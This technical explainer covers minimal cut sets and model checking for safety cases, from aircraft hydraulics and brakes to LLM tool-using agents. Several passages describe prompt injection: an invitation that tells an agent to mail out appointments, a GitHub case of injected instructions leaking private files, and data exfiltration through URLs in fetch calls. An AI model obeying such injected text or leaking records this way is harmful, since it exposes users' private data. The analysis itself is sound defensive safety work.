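# Formal analysis of fault combinations in safety cases for tool-using autonomous systems

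## What is a fault combination, and why does a safety case ask about it?

A fault combination is a set of component faults that can together put a system into a dangerous state, even if each fault alone would be harmless. Engineers who build aircraft, spacecraft and nuclear plants look for these combinations because they usually protect against a broken part with a spare, and spares stop helping when several things break together. Over the past two decades, they have used model checkers for some of this search. These are programs that work through the possible behaviours of a formal model. The question of which faults are dangerous together now also arises for software agents, in which a language model chooses the actions and other programs carry them out.

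The findings go into a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases, which safety-critical industries developed, as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Formalism in Safety Cases* (Rushby, 2010) divides a safety case into three parts: claims that make the word "safe" precise for one system in one setting, evidence about the system's design and construction, and an argument that connects the two. Once engineers have established a claim about a subsystem, it can serve as evidence in the case for the whole system. The older alternative is to follow a standard, which prescribes how to develop and test the system but leaves the argument unstated. Disasters under that approach prompted the move to safety cases, though Rushby also points to a 2009 official review, after the loss of a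 British Nimrod aircraft, that severely criticized a major safety case.

In one of Rushby's examples, the claim is that a control system is acceptably safe because its developers have eliminated or sufficiently mitigated all identified hazards. For that to hold, the list of hazards has to be complete, which is a matter of human judgement, and the system has to handle every hazard on the list. Defending the second point requires knowing what would cause each hazard. In the example, a fault analysis supports a limit of one in a million per year for a catastrophic hazard. A simpler claim of this kind, that no single fault causes the hazard, needs no probabilities.

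### Two batteries and a pump

Take a pump that keeps a cellar dry. Two batteries feed it, and either can run it alone.

A hazard is a system state or event that can lead to harm. In the cellar example, the hazard is "the water is rising and the pump is not running". A fault is a departure of one component from its specified behaviour. The example uses three faults: battery A is dead, battery B is dead, and the motor has seized.

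A cut set is a set of faults that allows the system to reach the hazard. Three faults form eight possible sets, counting the empty one, and five of these are cut sets: the four that include the seized motor, and the pair of dead batteries. Some contain faults that contribute nothing, such as a dead battery when the motor has already seized. Engineers therefore keep only the minimal cut sets, in which removing any fault would make the hazard unreachable. The pump has two, the motor by itself and the two batteries together. The number of faults in a cut set is its order, so the motor's is of order one and the batteries' is of order two. A minimal cut set of order one is a single point of failure. IEEE's *Fault Tree Analysis* notes that there is no redundancy at such a point, and in the pump the second battery does not protect against a seized motor.

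Here, "can reach" allows for cases where the faults are present but the event does not occur. Two dead batteries, for example, do not flood a cellar in a dry month. IEEE describes the faults in a minimal cut set as sufficient to cause the event, but *Causality and Temporal Dependencies in the Design of Fault Management Systems* (Bozzano, 2017) notes that some further condition in the environment may also have to hold. The environment is everything outside the system boundary that can affect the system, which for the pump includes the rain. Bozzano's weaker reading is the more cautious one to design by, because the owner of the cellar does not control the rain.

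Counting the faults in a minimal cut set can also mislead, because one event may produce several of them. A cut set of two dead batteries has order two, but a bad production batch or a defective shared charger could kill both. Such an event is called a common cause, and the faults it produces are not independent. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) treats a minimal cut set of identical components as a warning sign, because one manufacturing defect or environmental sensitivity can disable all of them.

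The example also implicitly assumes monotonicity, which means that an additional fault never prevents a hazard. This assumption holds for the flooded cellar, but it would not hold if the hazard were the pump running dry and overheating, because a dead battery would then help prevent the hazard.

Joshi, Heimdahl and colleagues (2006), in *Model-Based Safety Analysis*, found no firm consensus on even some of the basic terms. Stamatelatos and colleagues describe a drawbridge that opens at the wrong moment because its attendant gave the command. They count the opening as a fault of the bridge mechanism but not a failure, because the mechanism obeyed the command. Under the narrower definition above, the mechanism met its specification and the fault lies with the attendant. Under either definition, an analyst needs a specification to tell which component departed from it.

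### Backward from the hazard, forward from the fault

Engineers have two traditional ways of doing this by hand. Fault tree analysis starts at the hazard and works back to its causes. The analyst writes down only the immediate causes, then the immediate causes of those, and stops at faults that need no further splitting. Stamatelatos and colleagues call this thinking small. If no water comes out of a tap, the first candidates are a plugged tap and a lack of water at the tap; the water company comes much later. Applied to the pump, the method gives a small tree. The pump stands still if the motor has seized or if no power arrives, and no power arrives only if both batteries are dead:

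pump stopped = motor seized OR (battery A dead AND battery B dead)

The minimal cut sets can be read directly from that line. Larger trees require Boolean algebra first, because the same fault may appear on several branches.

Failure mode and effects analysis works in the opposite direction. The analyst lists the ways each component can fail and records how each failure affects the system. Stamatelatos and colleagues give the example of two amplifiers in parallel, each with a one-in-a-thousand probability of failing. Of those failures, 90% are "open", and the other amplifier keeps working. Another 5% are "short", and a short in either amplifier brings down the whole system. The remaining 5% cover 28 further failure modes, which the analysis counts as critical out of caution. The critical failures of both amplifiers add up to a probability of two in ten thousand. That is a tenth of what it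 would be if every amplifier failure were treated as fatal, but it is still well above zero because the spare amplifier doesn't protect against shorts.

The amplifier table has no row for both amplifiers failing open, because failure mode and effects analysis considers faults one at a time. If the amplifiers fail independently, the omission hardly matters, because the probability of both failing open is about eight in ten million. But if one bad batch tends to ruin both, that probability could approach nine in ten thousand, more than four times the total for everything the table counts.

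Analysts can extend the method to pairs of faults. Stamatelatos and colleagues show a grid for a fuel system with four valves. Each valve can stick open or closed, so the grid has eight rows and eight columns. They consider this feasible for systems with few redundant components, but a system with 100 possible faults has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, which is too many to fill in by hand.

Fault trees handle combinations better, since the analyst never has to enumerate them. But they depend on the analyst's knowledge of the system, and a tree covers only the faults its author judged realistic. Joshi and colleagues report that safety engineers build their trees from informal design documents, that different engineers often produce substantively different trees for the same system, and that the final version comes out of review and consensus building. Bittner, Bozzano and colleagues (2015),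 in *The xSAP Safety Analysis Platform*, likewise treat the manual work as tedious and error-prone. Both groups were arguing for automation, so they had a reason to emphasize the defects. But Stamatelatos and colleagues, who teach the manual methods, also call it foolhardy to think one analyst can correctly survey all the faults of a complex system and their effects.

### What a model checker does

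The automated version begins with a formal model, written in a language with exact rules, that describes the states each component can be in and how it moves between them. For each fault, engineers add a fault variable, which is true if the fault has occurred and false otherwise. They write the hazard as a condition that must never hold. A model checker then searches the model's possible behaviours for one in which that condition holds.

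If it finds one, it returns a counterexample, the step-by-step run that leads there. In the cellar, for example, the water might start to rise and the pump start on battery A. Battery A then dies, and the pump switches to battery B. Battery B dies too, and the pump stops while the water is still rising. The fault variables that are true at the end of the run form the cut set, here the two batteries. Rushby also compares counterexamples to cut sets.

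A tester tries some runs on the real system and learns nothing certain about the rest. Random testing can support a statistical estimate of the failure rate if the test cases occur as often as they would in operation, but Rushby puts the practical limit at about one failure in ten thousand demands, far short of one in a million. An exhaustive search covers every behaviour of the model, including sequences nobody thought to try, such as battery B failing halfway through the switchover.

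The search covers only the model, which can differ from the real cellar. If the engineers left out the shared charger, the search cannot find a run in which it ruins both batteries. The search can also return a spurious counterexample, which is a run that the model allows but the real system cannot produce, such as water rising in a cellar whose only inlet is shut. Some tools search only up to a fixed number of steps, so "exhaustive" then means exhaustive up to that length.

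### One tool call, from text to effect

An agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out by calling tools. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a series of rounds. In each round, the model decides whether to call a tool, and the result of the call feeds into the next round. The paper's running example is a calendar assistant that resolves scheduling conflicts, using one tool to list events, one to change an event and one to send mail.

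Suppose the user enters a medical appointment for noon tomorrow, when they already have a work meeting with a colleague, Bob. The software around the language model combines the assistant's instructions, descriptions of the tools and the relevant calendar entries into one long text, and passes it to the model. The model's output may include a tool call, which is a structured request to other software that names a tool and supplies the details, such as which event to change and its new start time of three o'clock. The meeting moves only when a separate program reads and runs the request. The tool's reply is then added to the text for the next round, in which the model requests an email to Bob, which can't be recalled once it is sent.

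A permission is a rule about which tool calls may take effect. Software outside the language model enforces it after the model requests a call and before the call runs. Doshi and colleagues propose to intercept and check every call at this point. A strict rule for the calendar assistant would refuse all outgoing mail once the agent has listed the user's events. A looser one would ask the user to confirm any mail that might contain private details. Because separate software enforces the rule, it holds regardless of what text the model produces, provided that software works.

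Their illustration has no such rule, and the mail to Bob discloses that the appointment is for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease. This happens without an attacker. The tools work as described, and the user has agreed to move the meeting, though not to the wording of the mail.

An attacker would come in earlier, where the calendar entries are added to the text. Anyone who can send the user an invitation can write its description, which might include an instruction to mail the week's appointments to an outside address. The language model receives the description as text, like everything else, and may treat it as an instruction. Text from an outside source that an agent treats as an instruction is called prompt injection. Doshi and colleagues cite a case on GitHub, a service where programmers store and share code, in which injected instructions led an agent to read sensitive files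 from a private project and then publish their contents in a public one. Reading files and publishing changes are both ordinary work for a coding agent, but doing one after the other caused the leak.

The people who write an agent's incoming text are therefore part of its environment, and some of them are trying to cause the hazard. When Doshi and colleagues modelled the calendar assistant and searched its runs exhaustively up to a fixed length, they quickly found counterexamples in which private data leaked into an external mail. With their rules in force, they found none. A reviewer of a safety case would want to know what happens when one of those rules is not in force because a label on the data is wrong or the checking program has a defect. Developers already state design goals in these terms. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes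 network controls designed so that a single compromise does not by itself open unauthorized access to the internet. Can anyone establish the claim "no single fault causes this hazard" for a system that contains a language model and takes part of its input from strangers?

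## How does a model checker find every set of faults that can cause a hazard?

The claim "no single fault causes this hazard" is easiest to examine on an agent small enough to analyze by hand. Suppose a company's customer service agent can read mail from strangers, look up customer records, send mail and fetch web pages. The hazard is that a customer record leaves the company.

A record can leak in two ways. The agent can email it to an outside address. A program blocks any such email that contains anything labelled confidential, and a member of staff must approve any that it lets through. The agent can also write the record into a web address and ask the fetch tool for that page, which reveals the record to whoever runs the website because they receive the full address. The only safeguard on the fetch tool is an allowlist of sites it may contact.

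The example has three faults:

- L (label missing): a record lacks its confidential label, so the label check lets it through.
- A (approved unread): the member of staff approves a mail without reading it.
- W (allowlist too wide): the allowlist includes a site that an outsider controls.

The formal model lets the language model request any call at any time, whatever strangers have written, so the language model is not on the list of faults. The analysis only has to determine what the safeguards let through.

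### The agent as a transition system

*Efficient Anytime Techniques for Model-Based Safety Analysis* (Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues, 2015) defines the problem on a transition system S = (V, F, I, T). V is the set of state variables, and a state gives each of them a value. F is the set of fault variables in V. The formula I is true of the possible starting states, and the formula T relates the values before a step to the values after it. A run is a sequence of states s0, s1, …, sk in which s0 satisfies I and each consecutive pair of states satisfies T.

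The mail agent needs six variables. "Request" has the value none, read, mail or fetch, where mail and fetch stand for the dangerous case, a call that tries to carry a record to an outsider. "Loaded" is true once a record is in the language model's text, and "out" is true once a record has left the company. The other three are L, A and W. At the start, the request is none and everything else is false. At each step the request can take any value, a read request makes "loaded" true from the next state on, and any fault variable may turn true and then stays true. One rule remains:

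next out = out OR (loaded AND request = mail AND L AND A) OR (loaded AND request = fetch AND W)

The hazard H is "out is true". Because "out" also appears on the right-hand side, a leak cannot be undone.

The definitions from the previous section can now be exact:

A set of faults C is a cut set for a hazard H if there is a run s0, …, sk such that H is true in sk and C contains exactly the faults in F that are true in at least one state of the run.

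C is a minimal cut set if it is a cut set and no proper subset of C is one.

The hazard only has to be possible, so a single run is enough. The definition counts every fault that occurs in that run, whether or not it contributed to the hazard. If the approver stops reading on Monday and a record leaves through the fetch tool on Tuesday, the run yields the cut set {A, W}, and only the minimality condition removes A.

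### Adding faults to a fault-free model

The rule for "out" has the faults written into it by hand. In a large project, a design engineer usually writes a model of the system working as intended, called the nominal model, and a tool adds the faults. The xSAP platform of Bittner and colleagues takes the nominal model, a library of fault templates, and instructions for matching templates to components. The library includes templates for outputs that stick at one value, turn random, go wrong only under some condition, or ramp down. A separate setting makes a fault permanent or sporadic. All three faults of the mail agent fit the "stuck at" template. The label is stuck at "public", the approval at "yes", and the allowlist's answer at "allowed".

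*The FSAP/NuSMV-SA Safety Analysis Platform* (Bozzano and Villafiorita, 2007) gives a code example of such an extension, using an older tool from the same institute. The example starts with a component that copies one bit from its input to its output. The tool renames the original output, adds a second version with the bit inverted, and creates a failure-mode variable that selects between them. The variable starts at "no failure" and can switch to "inverted", where it stays. Other components read the selected value under the output's original name, so nothing else in the model has to change.

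In this version, a fault forces the wrong output. Larraz and Tinelli (2022), in *Finding Locally Smallest Cut Sets using Max-SMT*, use a more permissive construction. Where the nominal model has a rule N, the extended model has

N OR (f AND N′)

where f is the fault variable and N′ is the faulty rule. When f is false, the component must follow N. When f is true, it may follow either rule at any step, which suits a loose connection or a tired approver better than a permanent inversion does.

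Adding faults to a model should not change its fault-free behaviour. *Fault-Aware Modeling and Specification for Efficient Formal Safety Analysis* (Habermaier, Knapp and colleagues, 2016) makes this a formal condition. Injecting faults may add behaviour but never remove any, and as long as no injected fault occurs, the extended model has the same runs as the original. The empty set of faults is therefore a useful test case. If it is a cut set, the hazard can occur with every part working, and there is no point yet in analysing faults.

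### Eight subsets

Three faults have eight subsets, few enough to check one at a time.

| Faults | Record by mail | Record by fetch | Cut set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | label check refuses | allowlist refuses | no |
| L | approver refuses | allowlist refuses | no |
| A | label check refuses | allowlist refuses | no |
| W | label check refuses | gets out | yes, minimal |
| L, A | gets out | allowlist refuses | yes, minimal |
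| L, W | approver refuses | gets out | yes |
| A, W | label check refuses | gets out | yes |
| L, A, W | gets out | gets out | yes |

The minimal cut sets are {W} and {L, A}. W alone can cause the hazard, so the claim is false for this design. The cellar pump had the same structure, with its motor corresponding to the allowlist and its batteries to the two mail safeguards.

Suppose the company also routes the fetch tool through the label check. The last bracket of the rule becomes (loaded AND request = fetch AND W AND L), and W alone no longer causes a leak. Three cut sets remain, {L, A}, {L, W} and {L, A, W}, and the first two are minimal. Both have order two, so the claim now holds in the model. But both contain L, so if a batch of old records came into the system without labels, one more fault would be enough to cause a leak, either an inattentive approver or a bad entry on the allowlist.

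For each cut set, the model checker can supply a run. The shortest one for {L, A} has three steps and is possible in both designs:

| State | Request | Record loaded | Faults so far | Record out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | no | none | no |
| 1 | read a record | no | none | no |
| 2 | mail the record outside | yes | L, A | no |
| 3 | none | yes | L, A | yes |

In state 1, the language model requests a customer record. By state 2, the record is in its text without a label, the language model has requested to mail it to an outside address, and the approver has stopped reading. So both safeguards let the mail pass, and in state 3 the record is outside. Bozzano and Villafiorita attach a run like this to every cut set because a list of faults alone doesn't show the sequence of events that connects them to the hazard.

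### Searching without listing the subsets

Each additional fault doubles the number of subsets. With 261 faults, the number in one aircraft brake model discussed below, it has 79 digits. A model checker therefore cannot go through the subsets one by one, and the usual procedure lets counterexamples decide which ones to look at. Kromodimoeljo and Lindsay (2015), in *Automatic Generation of Minimal Cut Sets*, set it out as a loop:

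1. Search for a run that reaches the hazard.
2. Collect the faults that occur in the run. They form a cut set.
3. Check whether some of these faults would have been enough without the others. If so, repeat with the smaller set until nothing more can go.
4. Record the minimal cut set, and forbid all further runs that contain every fault in it.
5. Return to the first step. Stop when the model checker proves that no run to the hazard remains.

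On the original mail agent, the search might begin with a run in which all three faults occur and the record leaves through fetch. Step 3 reduces {L, A, W} to {W}. Forbidding W rules out the four of the eight subsets that contain it. The next run must therefore use the mail tool, and it gives {L, A}, which cannot be reduced further. Forbidding that pair as well leaves only the empty set, {L} and {A}, and a single proof shows that none of these can cause the hazard.

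Step 4 removes only sets that contain a minimal cut set already on the list. If the final proof shows that no cut sets remain, then every cut set contains one of the sets on the list, so no minimal cut set is missing. A search that stops because it has run out of time, or because no new counterexample has turned up for a while, has found some dangerous combinations but has not shown that it found them all.

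### Decision diagrams, bounded search and IC3

The tools differ mainly in how they search for runs and how they prove that none are left. The oldest approach uses binary decision diagrams, which store a true-or-false function as a graph of yes-or-no questions. Repeated parts appear only once, so a small graph can sometimes represent an enormous set of states. Bozzano and Villafiorita start with the diagram for the starting states and add every state that one step can reach, until no new ones appear. They keep the states in which the hazard holds, discard all variables except the fault variables, and minimise the result. This gives all the minimal cut sets together, without the loop. However, the diagrams can also become too large to handle. Bozzano and colleagues, who helped to develop the approach, consider it typically inapplicable to problems of realistic size.

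Bounded model checking gives up on covering runs of every length. It fixes a number of steps k and writes out a formula with a separate copy of the variables for each state:

I(s0) AND T(s0, s1) AND … AND T(sk−1, sk) AND (H(s0) OR … OR H(sk))

A satisfiability solver then searches for values that make the formula true. Any values it finds describe a run that reaches the hazard. If none exist, no run of k steps or fewer reaches it. For the mail agent, the formula has no solution at k = 2 and several at k = 3. An engineer who stopped at two steps would have found no run to the hazard, even though the design has a single point of failure. In practice the bound is much larger than two, but the check can still miss hazards that take more steps to reach, unless another argument shows that longer runs add nothing new.

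The IC3 algorithm supplies such an argument. It looks for an inductive invariant, which is a condition that holds in every starting state, that no step can make false, and that rules out the hazard. Such a condition shows that the hazard is unreachable in runs of any length. Once the loop has forbidden W and the pair L and A, the mail agent has a simple inductive invariant, "out is false". It is true at the start, and neither bracket in the rule for "out" can now become true. Larger systems usually need a stronger condition than the absence of the hazard, and IC3 builds it from many small facts about states that the system cannot reach. If the hazard is reachable, IC3 returns a counterexample. Bozzano and colleagues use a variant that treats the fault variables as parameters and rules out the bad combinations one by one while it builds the proof.

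### Small sets first

The loop above can find cut sets in any order, so step 3 may take up much of the time. Kromodimoeljo and Lindsay avoid this step by searching first for runs with no faults, then with at most one, then at most two, and so on. When the limit reaches three, they have already excluded every cut set with two or fewer faults, so any new set with three faults must be minimal.

They compared the two search strategies on a model of the Airbus A320's hydraulics. The aircraft has three hydraulic systems, and the hazard is that fewer than two of them are working. The model has 11 faults and 21 minimal cut sets, of which five are of order two, ten of order three and six of order four. Both strategies found all 21. They shared a first pass of eight minutes, after which the search in arbitrary order took 57 minutes and the search by increasing order took five. A different method of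 finding single counterexamples found each one much faster but made the whole analysis slower. Its runs included many faults irrelevant to the hazard, up to nine in a run where two would have been enough, and removing them took the extra time.

Bozzano and colleagues constructed a small system that shows how much the search order can matter. It has N faults, each of which can cause the hazard alone, but the fewer faults occur, the longer the run must be to reach the hazard. An algorithm that checks short runs first therefore finds large combinations before small ones, and it generates 2^N − 1 counterexamples before it has the N minimal cut sets. For 20 faults, that is about a million counterexamples. An algorithm that checks combinations in order of increasing size finds the 20 single faults first and needs only 20 counterexamples.

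Engineers also want small sets first because combinations of few faults are usually the most likely. A search interrupted after finishing order three still gives a complete list of the single faults, pairs and triples that can cause the hazard, though larger sets may be missing. Bozzano and colleagues derive bounds on the hazard's probability from such partial lists.

Larraz and Tinelli count down instead when they want one cut set of the smallest possible size. Their algorithm starts by allowing all the faults, then lowers the limit on their number until the hazard can no longer occur. Proving that no run reaches the hazard is often harder than finding one that does, and counting down requires only one such proof, at the end, while counting up requires one at every level below the answer. This matters less for a full list of minimal cut sets, because every level has to be completed anyway.

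### How far the search scales

The most informative comparison of these methods is still the 2015 one by Bozzano and colleagues. They ran nine variants on 94 problems from aviation, with a limit of one hour and four gigabytes of memory for each. Eight problems came from an aircraft electrical system with 9 to 105 faults, 58 from designs for air traffic control with 47 faults, and 28 from an aircraft wheel-brake system with 261. Six of the variants are enough to see the pattern:

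| Method | Electrical (8) | Air traffic (58) | Wheel brakes (28) | All (94) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision diagrams alone | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Bounded search, then decision diagrams | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| IC3 with faults as parameters | 8 | 48 | 0 | 56 |
| Bounded search with IC3 for the proofs | 6 | 58 | 0 | 64 |
| IC3 with faults as parameters, faults false by default | 8 | 58 | 4 | 70 |
| The same, by increasing order | 8 | 58 | 6 | 72 |

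Most of the improvement came from replacing decision diagrams with IC3. About 20 lines of code then raised the number of problems solved from 56 to 70 by making the solver assume that a fault has not occurred unless the formula forces it to. Searching by increasing order solved only two more problems, both in the hardest group. Two versions of this search solved the same number of problems. The one that started each level from scratch spent 19,326 seconds on the problems it solved, while the one that carried its proofs over from one level to the next spent 7,837 seconds.

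The best method still failed to finish 22 of the 28 wheel-brake problems, largely because there are so many minimal cut sets to list. In one unfinished case, the search found every minimal cut set up to order four in 97 seconds: 6 pairs, 627 triples and 629 sets of four. It then found 38,950 sets of order five before the one-hour limit, but had not found them all. This hardly matters for a safety case that claims only that no single fault causes the hazard, because the search finished checking single faults and pairs in less than four seconds and found no single fault that does. The search could not support a claim about all combinations of five faults.

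Two later papers describe methods that save time by solving an easier problem. Larraz and Tinelli look for one small cut set instead of all of them. Their method finds any run that reaches the hazard, then uses a solver to find the run of the same length with the fewest faults. A longer run might need even fewer faults, so the result may not be the true minimum. On 436 problems where both this shortcut and the exact method found an answer, the shortcut found the minimum in 434 and was one fault too high in the other two, and it was 5.6 times faster on average. Larraz and Tinelli advise caution about these figures because they adapted the problems from models that weren't designed to tolerate faults. In most of the problems, almost any single fault caused the hazard, so a small cut set was easy to find.

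In the paper's worked example, an aircraft must stay below a certain altitude and has three altimeters so that one can fail. The controller averages the two closest readings and pushes the nose down when the result comes too near the limit. The designers would expect the smallest cut set to contain two faults, but the search finds one with a single fault. If a healthy altimeter can be wrong by 10 metres and the aircraft is at 1,000 metres, the healthy altimeters may read 990 and 1,010 while the broken one reads 971. The controller then averages 971 and 990 to get 980.5, an error almost twice as large as its safety margin allows for. Doubling the margin's allowance for measurement error raises the smallest cut set to two faults. The mistake is in that one constant, not in the use of three altimeters, and it is easy to miss because of the voting unless someone works through the numbers.

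The other way to speed up the analysis is to use a simpler model that records only how one component's failure causes others to fail. Circular dependencies are difficult to encode in such a model. If a generator needs a cooling pump and the pump runs on the generator's power, the failure of either one stops both, but a careless encoding also allows them to fail because of each other without any initial fault. In *Analysis of Cyclic Fault Propagation via ASP*, Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues (2022) tried answer set programming, a form of logic programming that does not accept conclusions supported only by themselves. One of their two encodings clearly outperformed an earlier solver-based method on a broad set of benchmarks, while the other helped less than they had hoped. Such models suit an early design with few details. They contain no tool calls, so analysing them would not reveal an order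 of calls that leaks a record.

### When another fault helps

Step 4 of the loop discards every superset of a cut set. This relies on monotonicity, the assumption that every set containing a cut set is also a cut set. Bozzano and colleagues make this assumption in all their algorithms and regard it as true of most aviation and space systems.

An agent can easily violate it through a safeguard that fails closed, which means that the safeguard blocks everything when it stops working. Suppose the original mail agent has a fourth fault, G: the mail gateway did not start, so no mail can leave the company. If G occurs, it is present from the beginning of the run. {L, A} is still a cut set, but {L, A, G} is not, because the unlabelled, unread mail cannot leave.

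If the gateway can also crash later, {L, A, G} becomes a cut set again, because the record can leave before the crash and remain outside. Whether the assumption holds therefore depends on how the safeguard fails, when faults can occur, and whether the hazard can be undone.

In a system that is not monotone, the loop still misses no cut set, since every cut set contains a minimal one, but it treats some harmless combinations as dangerous. For the mail agent, it treats {L, A, G} as dangerous although nothing leaks. This kind of error is usually acceptable in a safety case. The opposite inference is risky. A team that tests the agent with L, A and G together will see no leak, and may conclude that the agent is safe with any of those faults. If someone then repairs the gateway, records can leak.

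Engineers who need the exact answer can compute prime implicants, which may list faults that must be absent as well as faults that must be present. For the agent's mail route, the result would be "L and A and not G". Bozzano and Villafiorita illustrate this with a circuit that adds two bits and keeps only the last digit. Both inputs are zero, and the hazard is an output of one. It occurs if the adder is stuck at one, or if exactly one input is inverted. If both are inverted, the circuit adds one and one and outputs zero, so it appears to work. Their tool can do the analysis with or without the monotonicity assumption. However, the methods that scaled best in the 2015 comparison depend on that assumption, and Bozzano and colleagues list both dropping it and detecting when it fails as future work.

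The permissive rule of Larraz and Tinelli can also make the model monotone by construction, because it lets a component with a fault still follow its normal rule. A gateway with fault G could then block the mail or send it, so {L, A, G} would be a cut set. The drawback is that the analysis no longer counts failing closed as a safety benefit of the design.

### Allowing at most these faults

Deductive Cause Consequence Analysis gets monotonicity from its definition of a critical set instead of from the model. In the version by Habermaier and colleagues, a set of faults is critical if some run reaches the hazard and at most the faults in the set have occurred by then, and safe otherwise. The definition of a cut set required exactly the faults in the set to have occurred. Because "at most" allows some faults in the set not to occur, a leak that needs only L and A also makes {L, A, G} critical,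 whether or not there is a gateway, and adding faults to a critical set can never make it safe. Both definitions give the same smallest sets, because a set is critical if and only if it contains a cut set.

The procedure uses the model checker to test one set at a time, starting with the smallest. On the mail agent, the empty set, {L} and {A} are safe and {W} is critical, so the three larger sets that contain W need no check. The remaining set, {L, A}, is also critical, and the analysis finishes after five checks out of a possible eight. Any standard model checker can do these checks, and for each critical set it tests, it produces a run that shows how the hazard arises. In the worst case, the number of checks still grows exponentially with the number of faults.

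Habermaier and colleagues state that, because the list of minimal critical sets is complete, the hazard cannot occur as long as at least one fault from each set never occurs. In the original mail agent, the company would have to prevent W and also either L or A. In the redesigned agent, every minimal critical set contains L, so the company could concentrate on preventing L alone. If every record reliably had its label, neither the approver nor the allowlist could cause a leak in the model.

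The measurements come from three models with 7 to 11 faults: a railway crossing, a dialysis machine, and the system that keeps overheight lorries out of the wrong tubes of the Elbe Tunnel in Hamburg. One improvement is to remove the faults outside the set in question from the model, instead of forbidding them in the formula. For the tunnel, this cut the full analysis from 3,010 seconds to 33. Another is to record a fault only when it can make a difference. A defective timer, for instance, is irrelevant until it is due to go off. This refinement cut the tunnel model from 249 million states to 1.3 million, and the time needed to list them from a day and a half to 14 seconds.

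However, a tool based on decision diagrams generated all the states of a hand-written model of the same tunnel almost instantly, though it was the slower tool on the railway crossing. In the 2015 comparison, decision diagrams did badly on models with dozens or hundreds of faults. But an agent with ten faults and a handful of tools is closer in size to the tunnel than to the wheel brakes, and the choice of method may hardly matter for a model that small.

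## What has the method found in aircraft, vehicles and multi-agent protocols?

Engineers built the models of the A320 hydraulics and the wheel brakes to examine designs, though both appeared above as benchmarks for search speed. A model checker may only confirm fault combinations that the designers had already planned for, which is still useful evidence in a safety case, or it may find one they had missed. The published studies report many confirmations and a few combinations that the designers had missed.

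### Three hydraulic systems on the A320

An Airbus A320 moves its flaps, rudder and landing gear with three hydraulic systems, called Green, Yellow and Blue. Green has a pump driven by engine 1. Yellow has a pump driven by engine 2 and an electric pump. Blue has an electric pump and an emergency pump driven by an air turbine, which starts only if both engines fail at more than 100 knots. A transfer unit lets Green and Yellow power each other. In *Safety assessment using Behavior Trees and Model Checking* (2010), Lindsay, Winter and Yatapanage modelled this system for taxiing, take-off and climb. Their 11 faults cover the two engines, the five pumps, the transfer unit and the three distribution lines.

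The design has to meet two main requirements. Losing all three systems must take at least three independent failures, and losing two of them must take at least two. The model checker proved the first in 13 minutes and the second in 65. The first result was largely known, because Bieber, Castel and Seguin had shown a weaker version in 2002, in which hydraulic power could vanish for one step of the model. The stronger version depends partly on assuming that the aircraft finishes reacting to one failure before the next occurs.

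These proofs do not identify which combinations are dangerous. To find those for the hazard that only one system is still working, Lindsay and colleagues ran the counterexample loop from the previous section, excluding each cut set by hand. After ten rounds, the model checker proved that no pairs were left.

Their list has six pairs. Five are easy to follow: any two of the three distribution lines, or Blue's electric pump with either the Green or the Yellow line. The sixth, Green's engine pump and the transfer unit, is odd because losing both should disable only Green. Kromodimoeljo and Lindsay, who later automated these error-prone manual steps, found only five pairs. The sixth is probably a triple whose third member, the Blue line, was accidentally left out of the list. A reviewer could settle this by replaying the counterexample behind it.

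These results assume that the pilot has switched on both engines and Yellow's electric pump, and leaves them on. Without that assumption, the analysis found counterexamples in 5 to 12 minutes. In one, the pilot has not yet started engine 2 or the electric pump, and two failures, in the Blue line and Green's engine pump, remove all hydraulic power. In another, the pilot forgets the electric pump and both engines fail on the ground. Some others were spurious, such as one in which the pilot keeps switching an engine on and off before anything else can start.

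Modelling the pilot also took a lot of computing time. When the model included every pilot action and the property being checked excluded the runs that broke procedure, a proof that had taken 13 minutes took seven hours, and one that had taken 65 minutes had not finished after 24 hours.

Allowing pilot errors only adds runs to the model, so the earlier cut sets remain cut sets, though some may no longer be minimal. The proof that three failures are necessary had to be repeated, and this time it failed. If a design change only removes runs, earlier proofs still hold, but every earlier cut set has to be checked again. Most real changes both add and remove runs. A later analysis of the A320 extended the model in stages and used the earlier results in each new analysis, which saved considerable time and effort.

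### A misplaced accumulator

The wheel-brake model comes from AIR6110, in which the standards body SAE International works through the development of brakes for an imaginary airliner. The document presents four successive designs, with an informal argument for each change. Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues, including engineers from Boeing, rebuilt all four as formal models in *Formal Design and Safety Analysis of AIR6110 Wheel Brake System* (2015) and added a fifth, called 2bis.

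The brakes have a main and a backup hydraulic circuit, and a selector valve switches to the backup when the main circuit loses pressure. An accumulator, a store of pressurized fluid, supplies the backup circuit if that circuit's pump fails.

| Design | Hydraulic circuits | Control | Accumulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | one | one unit | no selector valve |
| 2 | two | two units | after the selector valve |
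| 2bis | two | two units | before the selector valve |
| 3 | two | one unit with two channels | after the selector valve |
| 4 | two | one unit with two channels | before the selector valve |

In designs 2 and 3, the accumulator sits between the selector valve and the brakes, so a fault in it can brake the wheels without a command. AIR6110 reports this flaw only in design 3 and corrects it in design 4, but the formal analysis also found it in design 2. The AIR6110 process had therefore compared the costs of designs 2 and 3 without identifying that they shared the flaw. The engineers already knew about the flaw but learned that they could have caught it one design earlier. The analysis found it in design 2 through routine checks of the model's properties, not through the list of cut sets.

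The cut sets were more useful for comparing designs. Bozzano and colleagues ran 3,150 fault-tree computations for different designs, hazards, selections of faults and size limits, and all but 61 finished within ten hours. Designs 2 and 3 had identical fault trees, and so did 2bis and 4. These matches support the decision to save money with a single two-channel control unit. However, the model treats the two channels as independent, and a fire could destroy both if they share a box. The team left this to a separate common-cause analysis.

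Moving the accumulator reduced the number of cut sets with two or more faults. Design 1 has no redundancy, so as expected, it never had fewer single points of failure than the other designs. But it was less likely to brake one wheel without a command. The designs had the same number of small cut sets for that hazard, but the components in those sets differed in reliability.

Much of the benefit came from writing the model. AIR6110 leaves out information that brake engineers are assumed to know, so specialists had to supply it. The team also simplified the physics. In the model, pressure is a whole number from 0 to 10, a wheel is either rolling or stopped, and the accumulator never runs empty, so the model excludes loss of braking from an empty accumulator.

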